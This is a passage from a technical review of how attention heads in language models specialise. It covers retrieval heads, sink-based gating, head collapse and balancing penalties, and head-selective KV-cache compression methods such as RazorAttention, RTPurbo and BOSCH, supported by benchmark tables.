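| 8 | 256 | 256 | 35.5 | 8.3 of 48 |
| 4 | 512 | 512 | 41.2 | 6.3 of 24 |
| 8 | 512 | 128 | 37.8 | not given |
| 8 | 128 | 512 | 31.3 | not given |

Wider queries and keys improved retrieval, while wider values alone had no effect, which suggests that finding the right token is harder than carrying its content. The scores are averages of three runs, with standard deviations between 3 and 8 points. At 3 billion parameters, with one run per width, the scores were 35.9, 36.7 and 50.9. Wider heads did not hurt performance on short tasks.

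Both models had six or seven retrieval heads, although the first had about four times as many full-context heads as the second. Retrieval heads made up 7 percent of full-context heads in the first model and 26 percent in the second. The number of retrieval heads may therefore depend on how many different retrieval jobs there are rather than on how many heads are available.

These results are consistent with a conflict between position and content, but they don't establish one. Tokui and colleagues applied rotary encoding to only 64 dimensions of each full-context head, whatever its width. This left 64 unrotated dimensions in a 128-dimensional head and 448 in a 512-dimensional head. The wider heads may have done better because position interfered less, or because picking one token out of thousands takes more dimensions.

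Keeping the width fixed and varying the number of rotated dimensions would help separate these possibilities. A more direct test would give every head two sets of query and key matrices, each with its own softmax, so that it could attend to nearby text and search distant text at the same time. If the conflict between these two tasks keeps most heads local, many more should begin to retrieve.

### Sinks as gates

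Heads may also become unequal because training rewards those that are already useful. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, develops this idea from the attention sink. Let a₀ be the weight a head puts on the sink, and suppose the sink's value vector is zero. The head's output then comes only from the other tokens:

output = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ = (1 − a₀) × Σⱼ ãⱼ vⱼ, where ãⱼ = aⱼ / (1 − a₀)

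The sums leave out the sink. The weights ãⱼ add up to one and are the weights the head would have without the sink. The factor g = 1 − a₀ scales the whole output, so it acts as a gate that is nearly closed when most of the attention goes to the sink.

If s₀ is the sink's attention score and sⱼ the score of token *j*, the softmax formula gives

g = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₀) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)) = σ(log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) − s₀)

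where σ is the sigmoid function. In "Mara called and she", head B's gate is σ(6.01 − 3), or 0.95. In "Rain fell and she", where there is no person to find, it is σ(1.39 − 3), or 0.17.

Some recent models build in such a gate. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next computes one for each head directly from the running state, also with a sigmoid. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, which works like a sink whose value vector is zero. In all three designs, every head has a gate whose setting changes from token to token.

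The paper compares the heads to the small networks in a mixture of experts, and the gates to the router that sets how much each network contributes. The comparison is loose, because a mixture of experts usually runs only the networks the router selects, whereas an ordinary attention layer computes every head and then scales down some of the outputs.

The derivation also depends on the sink's value being close to zero, which isn't true of every head. Setting the first token's value to zero in all the heads of Qwen3-8B lowered its average on nine tests from 70.4 to 64.1, and its MMLU score from 75.4 to 50.3. The 25-point loss on MMLU is substantial, although the paper calls the average drop negligible. Making the same change only in heads that gave the first token more than 75 percent of their attention on average left the nine-test average at 70.4. The gate is therefore a good description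 of heads that use the sink heavily, but it describes other heads less well.

### Head collapse

The paper defines a head's importance as its average gate value over many tokens. In models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, some heads had consistently high importance while many others had very little. The paper calls this head collapse, after a known problem in mixtures of experts, where the router keeps choosing the same few networks. The imbalance appeared worse in larger models.

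The unevenness of importance across heads was tracked during training by dividing the standard deviation of importance within each layer by its mean, then averaging over layers. This measure rose early in training and then levelled off, in models of every size tested and with all three kinds of gate. The proposed explanation is that heads that become dominant early receive more of the later updates.

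The formula for the output shows how that could happen. The training signal that reaches a token's value through a head is proportional to aⱼ = g × ãⱼ. With g = 0.05, it is a twentieth of what it would be with the gate fully open. The signal that adjusts these tokens' scores shrinks in the same way. A head that mostly attends to its sink therefore receives little training signal about what else to attend to.

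But a small signal doesn't necessarily mean slow learning. The models were trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients and so can compensate for a signal that is always weak. In models with a built-in gate, the heads became unequal early and sharply. In ordinary models, which first have to develop a sink with a small value, they became unequal more gradually. This timing fits the sequence that the paper proposes as a hypothesis, but it doesn't show that an early lead causes a head to dominate.

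Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, work out a similar feedback loop in a much simpler case. A single attention layer sees T random tokens of dimension d, and the correct output depends on just one of them, always in the same position. Let α be the attention on that token, Δ the lead of its score over the others, and w a measure of how well the layer has learned to turn the token into the right output. Leaving out the noise from irrelevant tokens, training changes w and Δ at these rates:

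rate of change of w = α(√d − αw) / d

rate of change of Δ = α(1 − α) × w(√d − αw) / d

At the start, w is 0 and α is only 1/T, so the score gets no training signal and w gets a very weak one. As w grows, the score begins to improve. This increases α, which makes w grow faster. The loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then falls abruptly.

The factor (√d − αw) is the remaining error, and learning stops when it reaches zero. Zucchet and colleagues analysed only one head, but the same logic suggests why a few heads might end up doing most of the retrieval. If several heads could learn the same task and one learns it faster, that head removes the error that would have trained the others.

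### Balancing the heads

If concentration comes from a head start, an incentive to share the work should reduce it. The ICML paper adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the heads in a layer become more unequal:

penalty = λ × Σ (over layers) H × (standard deviation of importance / mean importance)²

Here H is the number of heads in the layer, and λ is 0.0001 for models trained from scratch. A layer whose four heads have importances of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 contributes 5.3 before multiplying by λ. If all four are at 0.3, or all four are at 0.9, it contributes nothing. The penalty therefore pushes heads to be equally active on average, while still allowing them to be active for different tokens.

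The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with and without the penalty, on 20 tokens of educational web text per parameter. The table gives average scores on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, first without the penalty and then with it:

| Parameters | Ordinary attention | Learned sink, as in GPT-OSS | Built-in gate, as in Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
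| 0.6 billion | 39.54 → 40.82 | 40.31 → 41.11 | 40.43 → 41.35 |
| 1 billion | 42.59 → 43.35 | 43.27 → 43.75 | 42.69 → 43.98 |
| 2 billion | 45.46 → 46.83 | 46.35 → 46.50 | 46.30 → 47.70 |

All nine averages rose, by between 0.15 and 1.40 points. Prediction of new text also improved in all nine cases, though only by 0.1 to 0.7 percent. The table has one result per model, with no range over random seeds, so the smallest gains could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain improvement in all nine cases.

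Applying the same penalty to finished models did not work well. The dominant heads hardly changed, and the others opened their gates to match them. The researchers therefore left the most important heads in each layer out of the penalty and balanced only the rest. They fine-tuned three models on long reasoning texts, with and without this version. The table gives averages for six reasoning tests and six of LongBench's long-document tasks:

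| Model | Reasoning tests | LongBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.73 → 75.24 | 51.46 → 52.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.31 → 76.01 | 50.67 → 55.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.50 → 58.97 | 40.51 → 43.98 |

The long-document scores improved in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Llama's score on TriviaQA fell the most, from 46.3 to 41.8.

So very unequal activity is probably not the best arrangement, and some of it seems to be an artifact of training. Whether this applies to retrieval is much less clear, because the gate measures how much attention is off the sink, not how far away it goes. Head A, which only reads the previous token, has a gate of 0.96 in the "Mara" sentence, about the same as head B's. A model could therefore have perfectly balanced gates even if only a few heads did all of its distant reading.

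The models trained from scratch were tested only on short inputs, so their gains are weak evidence about long-range retrieval. The LongBench gains are more relevant, but in those experiments the method protected the most active heads by design, and we don't know whether these included the retrieval heads. A head whose gate opens only when there is something to retrieve may have low average importance, in which case the penalty would have acted on it.

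Balancing may even have made the heads more specialised. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the same heads were active on every dataset without the penalty. With it, activity was more even overall but varied more between datasets.

A better test could use the existing pairs of models trained from scratch, scoring and ablating each model's heads on texts as long as the models can handle. If self-reinforcement concentrates retrieval, the balanced model in each pair should have more retrieval heads, and removing its top few should do less damage. Another test would reset the leading retrieval heads to random weights early in training. If they lead only because of an early advantage, other heads should overtake them.

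### Learning the strongest patterns first

The order in which a model learns may give some heads an early advantage at retrieval. If nearby words are the most useful for prediction, all the heads should learn to read them first, and only some should later move on to rarer or weaker patterns.

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, observed this in small one-layer models. In the main example, each new token depended on the previous twelve, divided into three groups of four. The nearest group had the strongest influence and the farthest group the weakest. The model had three heads, the same as the number of groups. By step 60 of training, all three heads attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300, one had moved to the middle group while the other two stayed. By step 1,000, each head attended mainly to a different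 group.

The model learned the patterns in order of strength rather than closeness. When Yüksel and colleagues reversed the order of importance, it still learned the strongest pattern first. The heads also needed small random differences at the start to separate. When they started out identical, they all learned the strongest pattern. With too little data, the model never learned the weakest one.

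For each new pattern, one head specialised and the others adjusted to compensate. If large models behave similarly, the number of retrieval heads should depend on how many distinct distant patterns are worth learning. That would fit the nearly constant number Tokui and colleagues found. But "distant" in this experiment meant twelve tokens at most, and all the patterns were fixed positions. The heads specialised without any conflict between position and content, so such a conflict can't be the only reason for specialisation.

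In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied how the amount of training data affects this process. In their mathematical model, the heads must find the one token in a sequence that carries a signal, and the signal combines several features of different strengths. As the number of training sequences grows, heads specialise abruptly, first on the strongest feature and later on weaker ones. The derivation rests on an unproved assumption from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with its results. In small BERT models, heads that track grammatical relations also appeared abruptly over a certain range of dataset sizes.

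In the same theory, when there is little data and weak regularisation (a penalty on large weights), heads come to differ only because each has fitted different noise. Different attention maps therefore don't prove that the heads have divided any useful work.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed individual heads through the training of a two-layer model on real text. Their measure estimates how much information a head's weights contain:

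estimate = nβ × (average loss after small changes to the head's weights − original loss)

Here n is the number of text samples and β is a scaling constant. A high value means the weights must be set precisely. The heads began with similar curves, which then diverged by type. Heads that memorised many common word sequences ended with high values, while induction heads, which follow a simple rule, ended with low ones.

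The model learned common word sequences first, then developed previous-token heads, and then induction heads, as we would expect if distant copying depends on a local step. The heads that became previous-token and induction heads had helped to predict simple word sequences earlier in training. Since a head's function can change, the fact that local reading developed first can't alone explain why the other heads don't retrieve.

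Distance may delay retrieval further. In the simple case that Zucchet and colleagues analysed, doubling the sequence length about doubles the flat period before learning. They also trained small transformers to recall the value paired with a key when that key reappeared. Doubling the number of pairs made learning take almost five times as long, while repeating the relevant key within the text made it up to four times faster. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) suggests that in real pretraining, longer contexts help by containing more repetition but also make the right token harder to find.

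### Retrieval heads across training checkpoints

Bayram counted retrieval heads in 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, saved between 84 billion and 3,859 billion tokens into training. The count was about 100 until roughly 2,014 billion tokens, then rose sharply to between 300 and 449, except at one checkpoint where it dropped back to 112.

Bayram describes this as retrieval heads forming abruptly late in training. But the earliest checkpoint already had about 100 of them, so the study doesn't show when the first ones formed. The plateau of 300 to 449 heads is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a small group, since it is 29 to 44 percent of the model's 1,024 heads.

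The finished model has only 81 to 95 retrieval heads by the same kind of test, and Bayram does not explain the difference. All the checkpoints come from the first stage of pretraining, so later training may have concentrated retrieval again. Or many heads may have been close to the threshold, where a small change in attention could add hundreds to the count or remove them. The brief drop to 112 makes this second explanation more likely.

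Bayram's ablations used only the finished model. Repeating them on checkpoints before and after the rise would show whether the extra heads mattered. If they did, removing the 100 highest-scoring heads should destroy recall at the earlier checkpoints but not at the later ones. The timing may also be specific to the one training run that produced all the checkpoints.

The evidence about later training is more consistent. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B through 200 billion tokens of training that extended its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Of the 30 heads with the highest retrieval scores, 24 were still in the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens, and 28 or 29 stayed there from each later checkpoint to the next. The number of retrieval heads and their average score both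 rose.

Liang and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve, and that long-context training strengthens them. They compare only neighbouring checkpoints, so small changes could add up over the course of training. But even if every replacement were permanent, at least 17 of the original 30 heads would remain at the end. The model could already handle 32,000 tokens at the start, so this was not its first training on long texts.

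Tokui and colleagues first trained their models on texts of only 4,096 tokens. In the version with the narrowest heads, an average of four heads passed the retrieval test before long-context training, and all of them still passed afterwards, along with three more. When the researchers repeated this training with all the attention matrices frozen, models with the widest heads still scored 7.4 points higher on RULER than the pretrained model with a simple adjustment for long texts. Updating the attention matrices as well added only 2.3 points. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from changes in other parts of the model, such as the feed-forward networks, which altered what the heads received or how later layers used their output.

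*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found the same early growth, with the number of retrieval heads rising from 10 to 13 or 14 early in long-context training and then levelling off. Performance on long texts kept improving after that, so a model can get better at using distant text without gaining more heads that pass this test.

One could test whether the order of learning also limits the number of retrieval heads by training two models on the same texts, with those that depend heavily on distant information placed early for one model and late for the other. If what heads learn early keeps the number small, the model trained on these texts first should end up with more retrieval heads. If both models end up with the same number, the order probably determines only which heads become retrieval heads.

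### Penalties and thresholds

Some of the apparent concentration comes from the methods used to measure it. In All-or-Here Attention, every use of the full context carries the same penalty, which can turn gradual differences between heads into a sharp division. Suppose ten heads benefit from the full context by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. With a penalty of 0.85, only the last two heads use it and they look like a special group, whereas all ten would use it if the penalty were 0.05.

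The strength of the penalty also limits how concentrated use can be. With Luo and colleagues' weakest penalty and a 128-token window, heads used the full context for an average of 53.5 percent of tokens. No head can exceed 100 percent, so the busiest tenth of heads could account for at most 19 percent of all use. At an average of 6.7 percent, the busiest tenth could account for all of it. A few heads can therefore dominate only when the penalty is strong enough to make total use low.

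Retrieval scores have a similar problem, since the cut-off and the choice of test determine how large the group appears.

If penalties and thresholds fully explained the group, it would have no natural boundary, and the heads just inside it would matter about as much as those just outside. To check this, one could train routers on a frozen model at several penalties and plot every head's usage each time. If the same heads stay at the top, the ranking reflects the model, even though the penalty determines how many count as heavy hitters. Removing heads in small batches from the top of the ranking down would then show whether the damage falls off gradually or stops at some point.

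Measurement can't account for all of the concentration, because ablation applies no penalty and still shows large differences between heads. When Bayram knocked out heads in the finished OLMo-2-7B, for example, recall was destroyed only when the retrieval heads were removed. A threshold set how many heads counted as retrieval heads, but it could not have made removing them so much more damaging than removing random heads.

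## Giving the full context only to the heads that need it

If most heads work on nearby text, limiting them to that text should reduce a model's performance only slightly. DuoAttention tests this with a learned gate for each head, and other methods use scores or a search to choose which heads keep the full context.

### How much of the cache remains

Engineers usually run the model on a calibration text, score every head by how strongly it attends to relevant distant tokens, and rank the heads. The top heads keep their whole key-value cache, while the others keep only the attention sinks and the most recent tokens.

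Let r be the share of heads that keep the full context, w the number of tokens kept for each of the others, and N the length of the text. The share of the cache that remains is

r + (1 − r) × w / N

If 15 percent of heads keep the full context of a 131,072-token text and the others keep 4,096 tokens, the cache takes up 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.031, or about 18 percent, of its full size. The heads limited to 4,096 tokens account for less than 3 of those 18 percentage points. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the same split would leave 57.5 percent of the cache, so the method is useful mainly for long texts.

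This sum assumes that every head has its own keys and values. When query heads share a set, as in most current models, confining one of them saves no cache while the others still use the full context, as Ghaddar and colleagues point out. If a share p of query heads needs distant text, and these heads are scattered at random among groups of g, the share of groups that must keep everything is

1 − (1 − p)^g

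| Query heads that need distant text | Own keys | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.5% | 33.7% |
| 15% | 15% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

With 15 percent of heads and groups of four, the remaining cache in the 131,072-token example rises from 18 to 49 percent.

Real retrieval heads are less scattered than this. Bayram's retrieval heads fall in 12 percent of the groups in Llama-3.1-8B and 25 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, while random placement would spread them over 17 percent and 42 percent. This clustering recovers some of the saving.

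### RazorAttention and RTPurbo

RazorAttention (2024) uses no training to decide which heads get the full context. According to Ghaddar and colleagues, its calibration text is a block of random tokens repeated four times. A head scores well if it attends to the previous occurrence of the current token, or to the token that followed that occurrence. Because the tokens are random, grammar and memorised phrases can't help a head score well.

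RTPurbo, which *Full Attention Strikes Back* introduced in May 2026, uses ordinary text to choose which heads keep the full context. It inserts the same passage near the beginning and end of one long web document, then adds up each head's attention from the later copy to the earlier one. In Qwen3-Coder-30B, the 210 highest-scoring of 1,536 query heads keep the full context, a share the paper rounds to 15 percent. The other heads attend only to the first four tokens and the latest 8,192.

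Most heads in the resulting map have low scores, and the high scores are almost all in the second half of the model, though one of the three retrieval heads that the paper examines closely is in layer 2. A reasoning model from the same family has a similar map. The paper presents this as evidence that specialisation is a general property of pretrained models, but two closely related models are weak evidence for that. It also reports that scores are stable enough across documents for one calibration text to be enough, but it doesn't quantify the stability.

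While processing the prompt, the retrieval heads apply ordinary attention to all of it. During generation, each head computes exact attention over only the tokens estimated to receive 90 percent of its attention. RTPurbo makes this estimate using queries and keys that it learns to compress to 16 dimensions for each head, before rotary encoding.

Training has two stages of about 600 steps each. The first stage freezes the model and trains about 860,000 new compression parameters to reproduce the original attention weights. The second stage updates the model's own weights to match the original model's probabilities for the ten most likely next tokens, using only about 1.2 million target tokens.

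The paper compares RTPurbo with RazorAttention, both with 15 percent of heads at full context:

| Test | Original model | RazorAttention | RTPurbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench | 53.80 | 52.98 | 54.24 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 89.65 | 88.69 | 90.0 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 86.23 | 85.11 | 85.49 |

On two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, the original reasoning model and its RTPurbo version each scored 86.67 percent. RazorAttention limited the context of 85 percent of heads, and the score fell by only about one point. RazorAttention's scores are lower than RTPurbo's, but they are better evidence about the original model because its heads were not trained to adapt to the limit.

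Varying the share of heads with full context gives a rough idea of how many need it. Raising the share from 15 to 30 percent made almost no difference. Cutting it to 10 percent lowered MMLU-Pro mathematics scores from 88.2 to 79.3, but scores on a needle test with competing keys fell only from 98.8 to 97.4. The large mathematics loss is surprising because the prompts are short, and the 8,192-token window covers the whole text until the answer gets long. Answers averaged about 10,000 tokens, so the loss may come from the longest ones. It may instead come from differences in how well the retraining worked.

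Retrieval heads differ in how many tokens they need. In a 64,000-token text, one head needed 21 tokens to cover 90 percent of its attention, while another needed 24,621, more than a third of the text. A head that spreads its attention so widely is doing something other than looking up one fact. The number of tokens also depends on the query. In one example, two tokens held 96.6 percent of the attention for a needle question, while the word "Galápagos" in a long passage needed about 8,000 to reach 90 percent. Giving every retrieval head a fixed shortlist of 4,096 tokens instead lowered the 64,000-token RULER score from 85.49 to 70.53.

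With a million tokens, RTPurbo made a single attention layer 9.36 times as fast when reading the prompt and about twice as fast when generating output. The whole model speeds up less because its other parts take as long as before.

The memory saving is harder to judge because the model's query heads share keys in groups of eight, and the paper does not report how many of the 192 groups contain a retrieval head. The 210 retrieval heads would occupy 27 groups (14 percent) if packed as tightly as possible, and about 46 percent of all groups if scattered at random over the second half of the model.

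### Ranking heads or searching for a set

A ranking scores each head separately, but the value of giving one head the full context depends on which others have it. Suppose two heads retrieve the same names, a third retrieves dates, and only two heads can keep the full context. If the two name heads score highest, choosing by rank keeps both, and the model can no longer retrieve distant dates. Keeping one name head and the date head would preserve retrieval of both.

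Ghaddar and colleagues' method, BOSCH, searches for such combinations by trying them. It works through the model from the top layer to the bottom, confining the target share of heads in each layer and measuring how well the model still finds planted facts. Layers where accuracy falls least then get a larger share of confined heads. Finally, it searches within groups of layers, choosing heads from several layers together. Heads that share keys always switch together, and the model's weights never change.

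Every trial runs the model on 64 texts of 32,000 tokens. A full search takes up to 4 hours for Qwen3-1.7B and 14 hours for the 30-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, while a ranking takes less than an hour.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with a 1,024-token window. Each cell gives the needle score, then the LongBench score. The original model scores 99.1 and 57.1. The rankings row uses the best of six methods for each score separately, which makes the rankings look slightly better than they are.

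| How the researchers chose what to confine | 25% confined | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over heads | 98.9 / 52.2 | 90.3 / 41.8 | 72.7 / 31.6 | 42.5 / 28.6 |
| Best ranking of heads | 98.0 / 51.1 | 89.3 / 34.7 | 64.9 / 29.3 | 33.9 / 27.3 |
| Search over whole layers | 93.2 / 47.7 | 89.7 / 36.3 | 40.6 / 30.4 | 13.0 / 22.0 |
| Layers at regular intervals | 72.9 / 43.3 | 19.0 / 34.2 | 12.7 / 29.1 | 12.6 / 23.5 |

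Searching does little better than ranking when a quarter of the heads are confined, but its advantage on the needle test is larger when three quarters are. If half the layers are confined instead, a well-chosen set of layers does almost as well on the needle test as a well-chosen set of heads, while confining regularly spaced layers nearly destroys retrieval. At 75 percent, confining even the best set of layers found works much worse than confining individual heads, as we would expect if many layers contain a few retrieval heads among many local ones.

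These losses are far larger than RTPurbo's or RazorAttention's. The difference is largest for RazorAttention's ranking, which both papers tested on Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. *Full Attention Strikes Back* reports a loss of about one point when 85 percent of heads were confined, whereas Ghaddar and colleagues found that confining 75 percent cut the needle score from 99.4 to 37.2.

Several differences in the set-up could explain this. Ghaddar and colleagues' sliding window is an eighth as long as RTPurbo's and makes no separate provision for sinks, so a confined head may lose access to the sink tokens as well as to distant text. They also score a group by the average of its heads. In the 30-billion-parameter model, a group with one head scoring 0.8 and seven scoring zero averages only 0.1, so an important retrieval head could be confined. They report, though, that averaging worked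 better than taking the highest score in early tests. Widening the window generally improved the results. Testing the claim that most heads can work locally therefore requires specifying a window size and a rule for sinks.

The search also picks different heads for different target shares. Between 26 and 30 percent of the heads that BOSCH confined at a target of 25 percent had full context at a target of 50 percent. If the two choices were unrelated, that figure would be 50 percent, so the sets overlap more than they would by chance, but only moderately.

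Some of that turnover could be noise in the search, because many sets may work about equally well and each search tries only a small fraction of them. To check that the changes mattered, the researchers confined the heads that had regained full context and freed the same number of others at random. At the 50 percent target, Qwen3-8B's needle score fell from 90.3 to 79.5. But any random change to an optimised set might lower the score by a similar amount. Confining a random group of free heads instead would test this, and repeating the search with a different seed would show how much turnover comes from chance.

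After training on 2.5 billion more tokens with 75 percent of heads confined, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models nearly regained their original needle scores and recovered a good part of what they had lost on LongBench. Models with regularly spaced layers recovered less.

The memory results agree with the cache formula. On the same hardware, the original Qwen3-8B ran out of memory beyond 256,000 tokens. Confining half the heads roughly doubled the limit, and confining three quarters let the model process the longest text tested, one million tokens.

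### Which tasks fail first

Finding one planted fact is among the last long-context abilities to go. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B on LongBench's categories, plus GSM8K, with the heads chosen by BOSCH:

| Task | Original | 25% confined | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching and counting passages | 63.0 | 61.3 | 12.6 | 6.4 |
| Questions on several documents | 41.9 | 33.5 | 23.5 | 14.8 |
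| Questions on one document | 45.5 | 37.1 | 32.3 | 20.2 |
| Code completion | 66.6 | 59.8 | 54.0 | 32.6 |
| Tasks learned from examples in the prompt | 70.3 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 51.4 |
| School mathematics | 85.8 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 74.0 |
| Summarising | 26.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 21.6 |

Questions on several documents lose the largest share of their score at 25 percent. At 50 percent, matching and counting passages loses four fifths of its score. Most of that category asks the model to identify which of many passages a summary describes. The model can find a planted fact through a distinctive word, but to match a summary it has to compare the meaning of whole passages. That may require some heads to gather each passage and others to collect the results.

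A fact is also harder to find when the text contains similar facts with other keys. In 32,000-token texts, the original Qwen3-8B found 99.9 percent of single facts and 94.5 percent when similar facts were present. With half its heads confined, it found 96.3 and 61.9 percent, and with three quarters confined, 84.9 and 27.4 percent.

*Full Attention Strikes Back* found a similar pattern with a longer window. RazorAttention scored 99.73 on single facts in 64,000-token texts, compared with 100 for the original model. On variable tracking, where the model follows a chain of assignments such as "X = Y", it scored 91.52, compared with 96.80. It lost about 9 points on MuSiQue, while RTPurbo lost only 3.

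Summarization may seem robust largely because of how it is scored. LongBench judges summaries mainly by overlap with a reference text, and a fluent summary of part of a document can share many words with a summary of all of it. BOSCH also gave retrieval of planted facts an unfair advantage, because its search chose heads for their performance on that task. A search that used questions on several documents might have kept different heads, and the tasks might then fail in a different order. A needle test is therefore a poor basis for choosing heads in a model that has to compare contracts.

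### Training against a copy without retrieval heads

Retrieval scores can also guide training, without taking any context away. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) introduced RetMask, which trains a model to prefer its own answers to those of a damaged copy. They find the retrieval heads with Wu and colleagues' score, zero them in the copy, and give both versions the same chat prompts. They then train the original with direct preference optimization, which makes its own answers more likely relative to the copy's, without any person or other model judging the answers.

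On HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's average score at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.40 to 48.68. Masking random non-retrieval heads in the copy gave 47.19, so about a third of the gain doesn't depend on choosing retrieval heads. The score for reordering passages by relevance rose from 13.73 to 18.16, and the score for writing answers with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25, a 70 percent increase from a very low base.

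The training prompts averaged 64 tokens and the answers 495, so training on short texts improved the model's performance on long ones. Training also strengthened the heads that the method masked. In Llama, the retrieval scores of these 40 heads rose by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads.

Ma and Okazaki report that gains are larger in models where retrieval scores are concentrated in fewer heads. If most retrieval goes through a few heads, masking them should produce clearly worse answers and a stronger training signal. Llama, whose scores are the most concentrated, did gain the most over its untrained version. But the comparison comes out differently against models trained with other heads masked. These are averages over texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, calculated from the published scores:

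| Model | Gain over the untrained model | Gain over training with non-retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.86 | 1.09 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.28 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.39 | 0.50 |

By the stricter comparison, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct benefits most from masking the right heads, although Ma and Okazaki describe its retrieval scores as widely distributed. Training with other heads masked made Olmo worse but helped Llama. A link between how concentrated the retrieval scores are and how much a model gains from masking is plausible but has little evidence, since the comparison covers only four models and one of them isn't directly comparable because it writes out its reasoning during scoring.

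RetMask shows that retrieval heads affect answers to ordinary chat prompts. If they didn't, the copy with those heads masked would have answered much like the original, and training against its answers would have taught the model little about retrieval.

### Splitting the work before training

A designer can decide from the start which heads may read far back, instead of finding local heads in a finished model. *Making Every Head Count* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives each head its own band of distances. With 1,024 tokens and eight heads, one head reads from 0 to 127 tokens back, the next from 128 to 255, and so on up to 1,023. Together the heads cover every distance once, and training runs about twice as fast.

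This division differs from the one that seems to develop naturally, in which a head like head B in the "Mara" example follows one rule at any distance. With fixed bands, a name 100 tokens back belongs to one head and a name 200 tokens back to another, so both heads would have to learn the same rule. The published formula also leaves many heads with nothing to attend to. In a 1,024-token text, the farthest head has no token in range until token 897, and 44 percent of all token-and-head pairs have none.

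Zhao and colleagues report slightly better scores than with ordinary attention, for example an average of 0.353 against 0.340 in a 7-billion-parameter model. But most scores are close to chance. On Winogrande, where guessing scores 0.5, the two models got 0.496 and 0.504. The study used texts of at most 4,096 tokens and included no retrieval test. The results show that models can train with this restriction, but provide little evidence about whether it suits long-range retrieval.

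*Asymmetric Attention Heads*, Zhao's separate study of unequal windows, allows more overlap. A small network chooses the windows from statistics of the heads' activity, but its weights stay at their random starting values, and the next-token loss never adjusts its choices. This may help explain why fixed or random windows could do about as well. Narrower windows also don't always reduce computation. In tests with FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, the unequal windows required about 60 percent more arithmetic operations than full attention.

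Many models make the split by layer, which is simpler to run. Ghaddar and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-OSS as one that combines full attention with sliding windows from the start of training. When they instead imposed windows on half the layers of an already trained Qwen3-8B, at regular intervals, its needle score fell from 99.1 to 19.0, because some of those layers already contained retrieval heads. A model that trains with such windows can develop its retrieval heads in the full-context layers, as Tokui and colleagues' models did with only a quarter of their layers at full context. The success of these designs shows that a model doesn't need access to distant tokens in every layer, but not how many heads within the full-context layers use that access.

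### When heads agree on which tokens matter

Some methods for speeding up attention rely on heads being alike. ProxyAttn (2025), as Ghaddar and colleagues describe it, uses the attention of a few representative heads to rank blocks of text for all the heads in a layer. Each head then gets its own number of blocks from the shared ranking. This can work only if largely the same blocks matter for every head, which seems to conflict with the idea that heads specialise.

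Heads can rank distant blocks in the same order and still differ greatly in how much attention they give them. Suppose a retrieval head gives three distant blocks 60, 10 and 5 percent of its attention, while a local head gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05 percent and the rest goes to recent tokens. The rankings are identical, but confining each head to a window of recent tokens would remove 75 percent of the retrieval head's attention and less than 1 percent of the local head's. ProxyAttn allows for some of this difference by giving heads separate budgets.

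Some of the agreement between heads may also come from attention sinks. If most heads put much of their weight on the opening marker, they will all rank the first block highly even if they have nothing else in common. A fair test would remove the sinks and nearby text, then compare how heads rank the remaining blocks.

The size of a head's budget is a poor guide to whether the head needs distant text. Ghaddar and colleagues ranked heads by their ProxyAttn budgets and treated those that needed few blocks as local. With half of Qwen3-8B's heads confined to local text, this ranking gave a needle score of 71.6, compared with 89.3 for the best ranking. A head can need few blocks because it attends only to recent text, or because it attends only to the relevant sentence far away. This measure would class RTPurbo's retrieval head as local, because that head needed only 21 tokens in a 64,000-token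 text.

Agreement would count against specialisation if the local heads also needed the distant blocks that they rank highly. To test this, one can remove those blocks from the local heads but keep them for the retrieval heads. RazorAttention comes close to this test. Its small average loss suggests that most heads can do without the distant blocks on many tasks, but its larger losses on MuSiQue and variable tracking suggest that some of the heads that lost those blocks had still been contributing.
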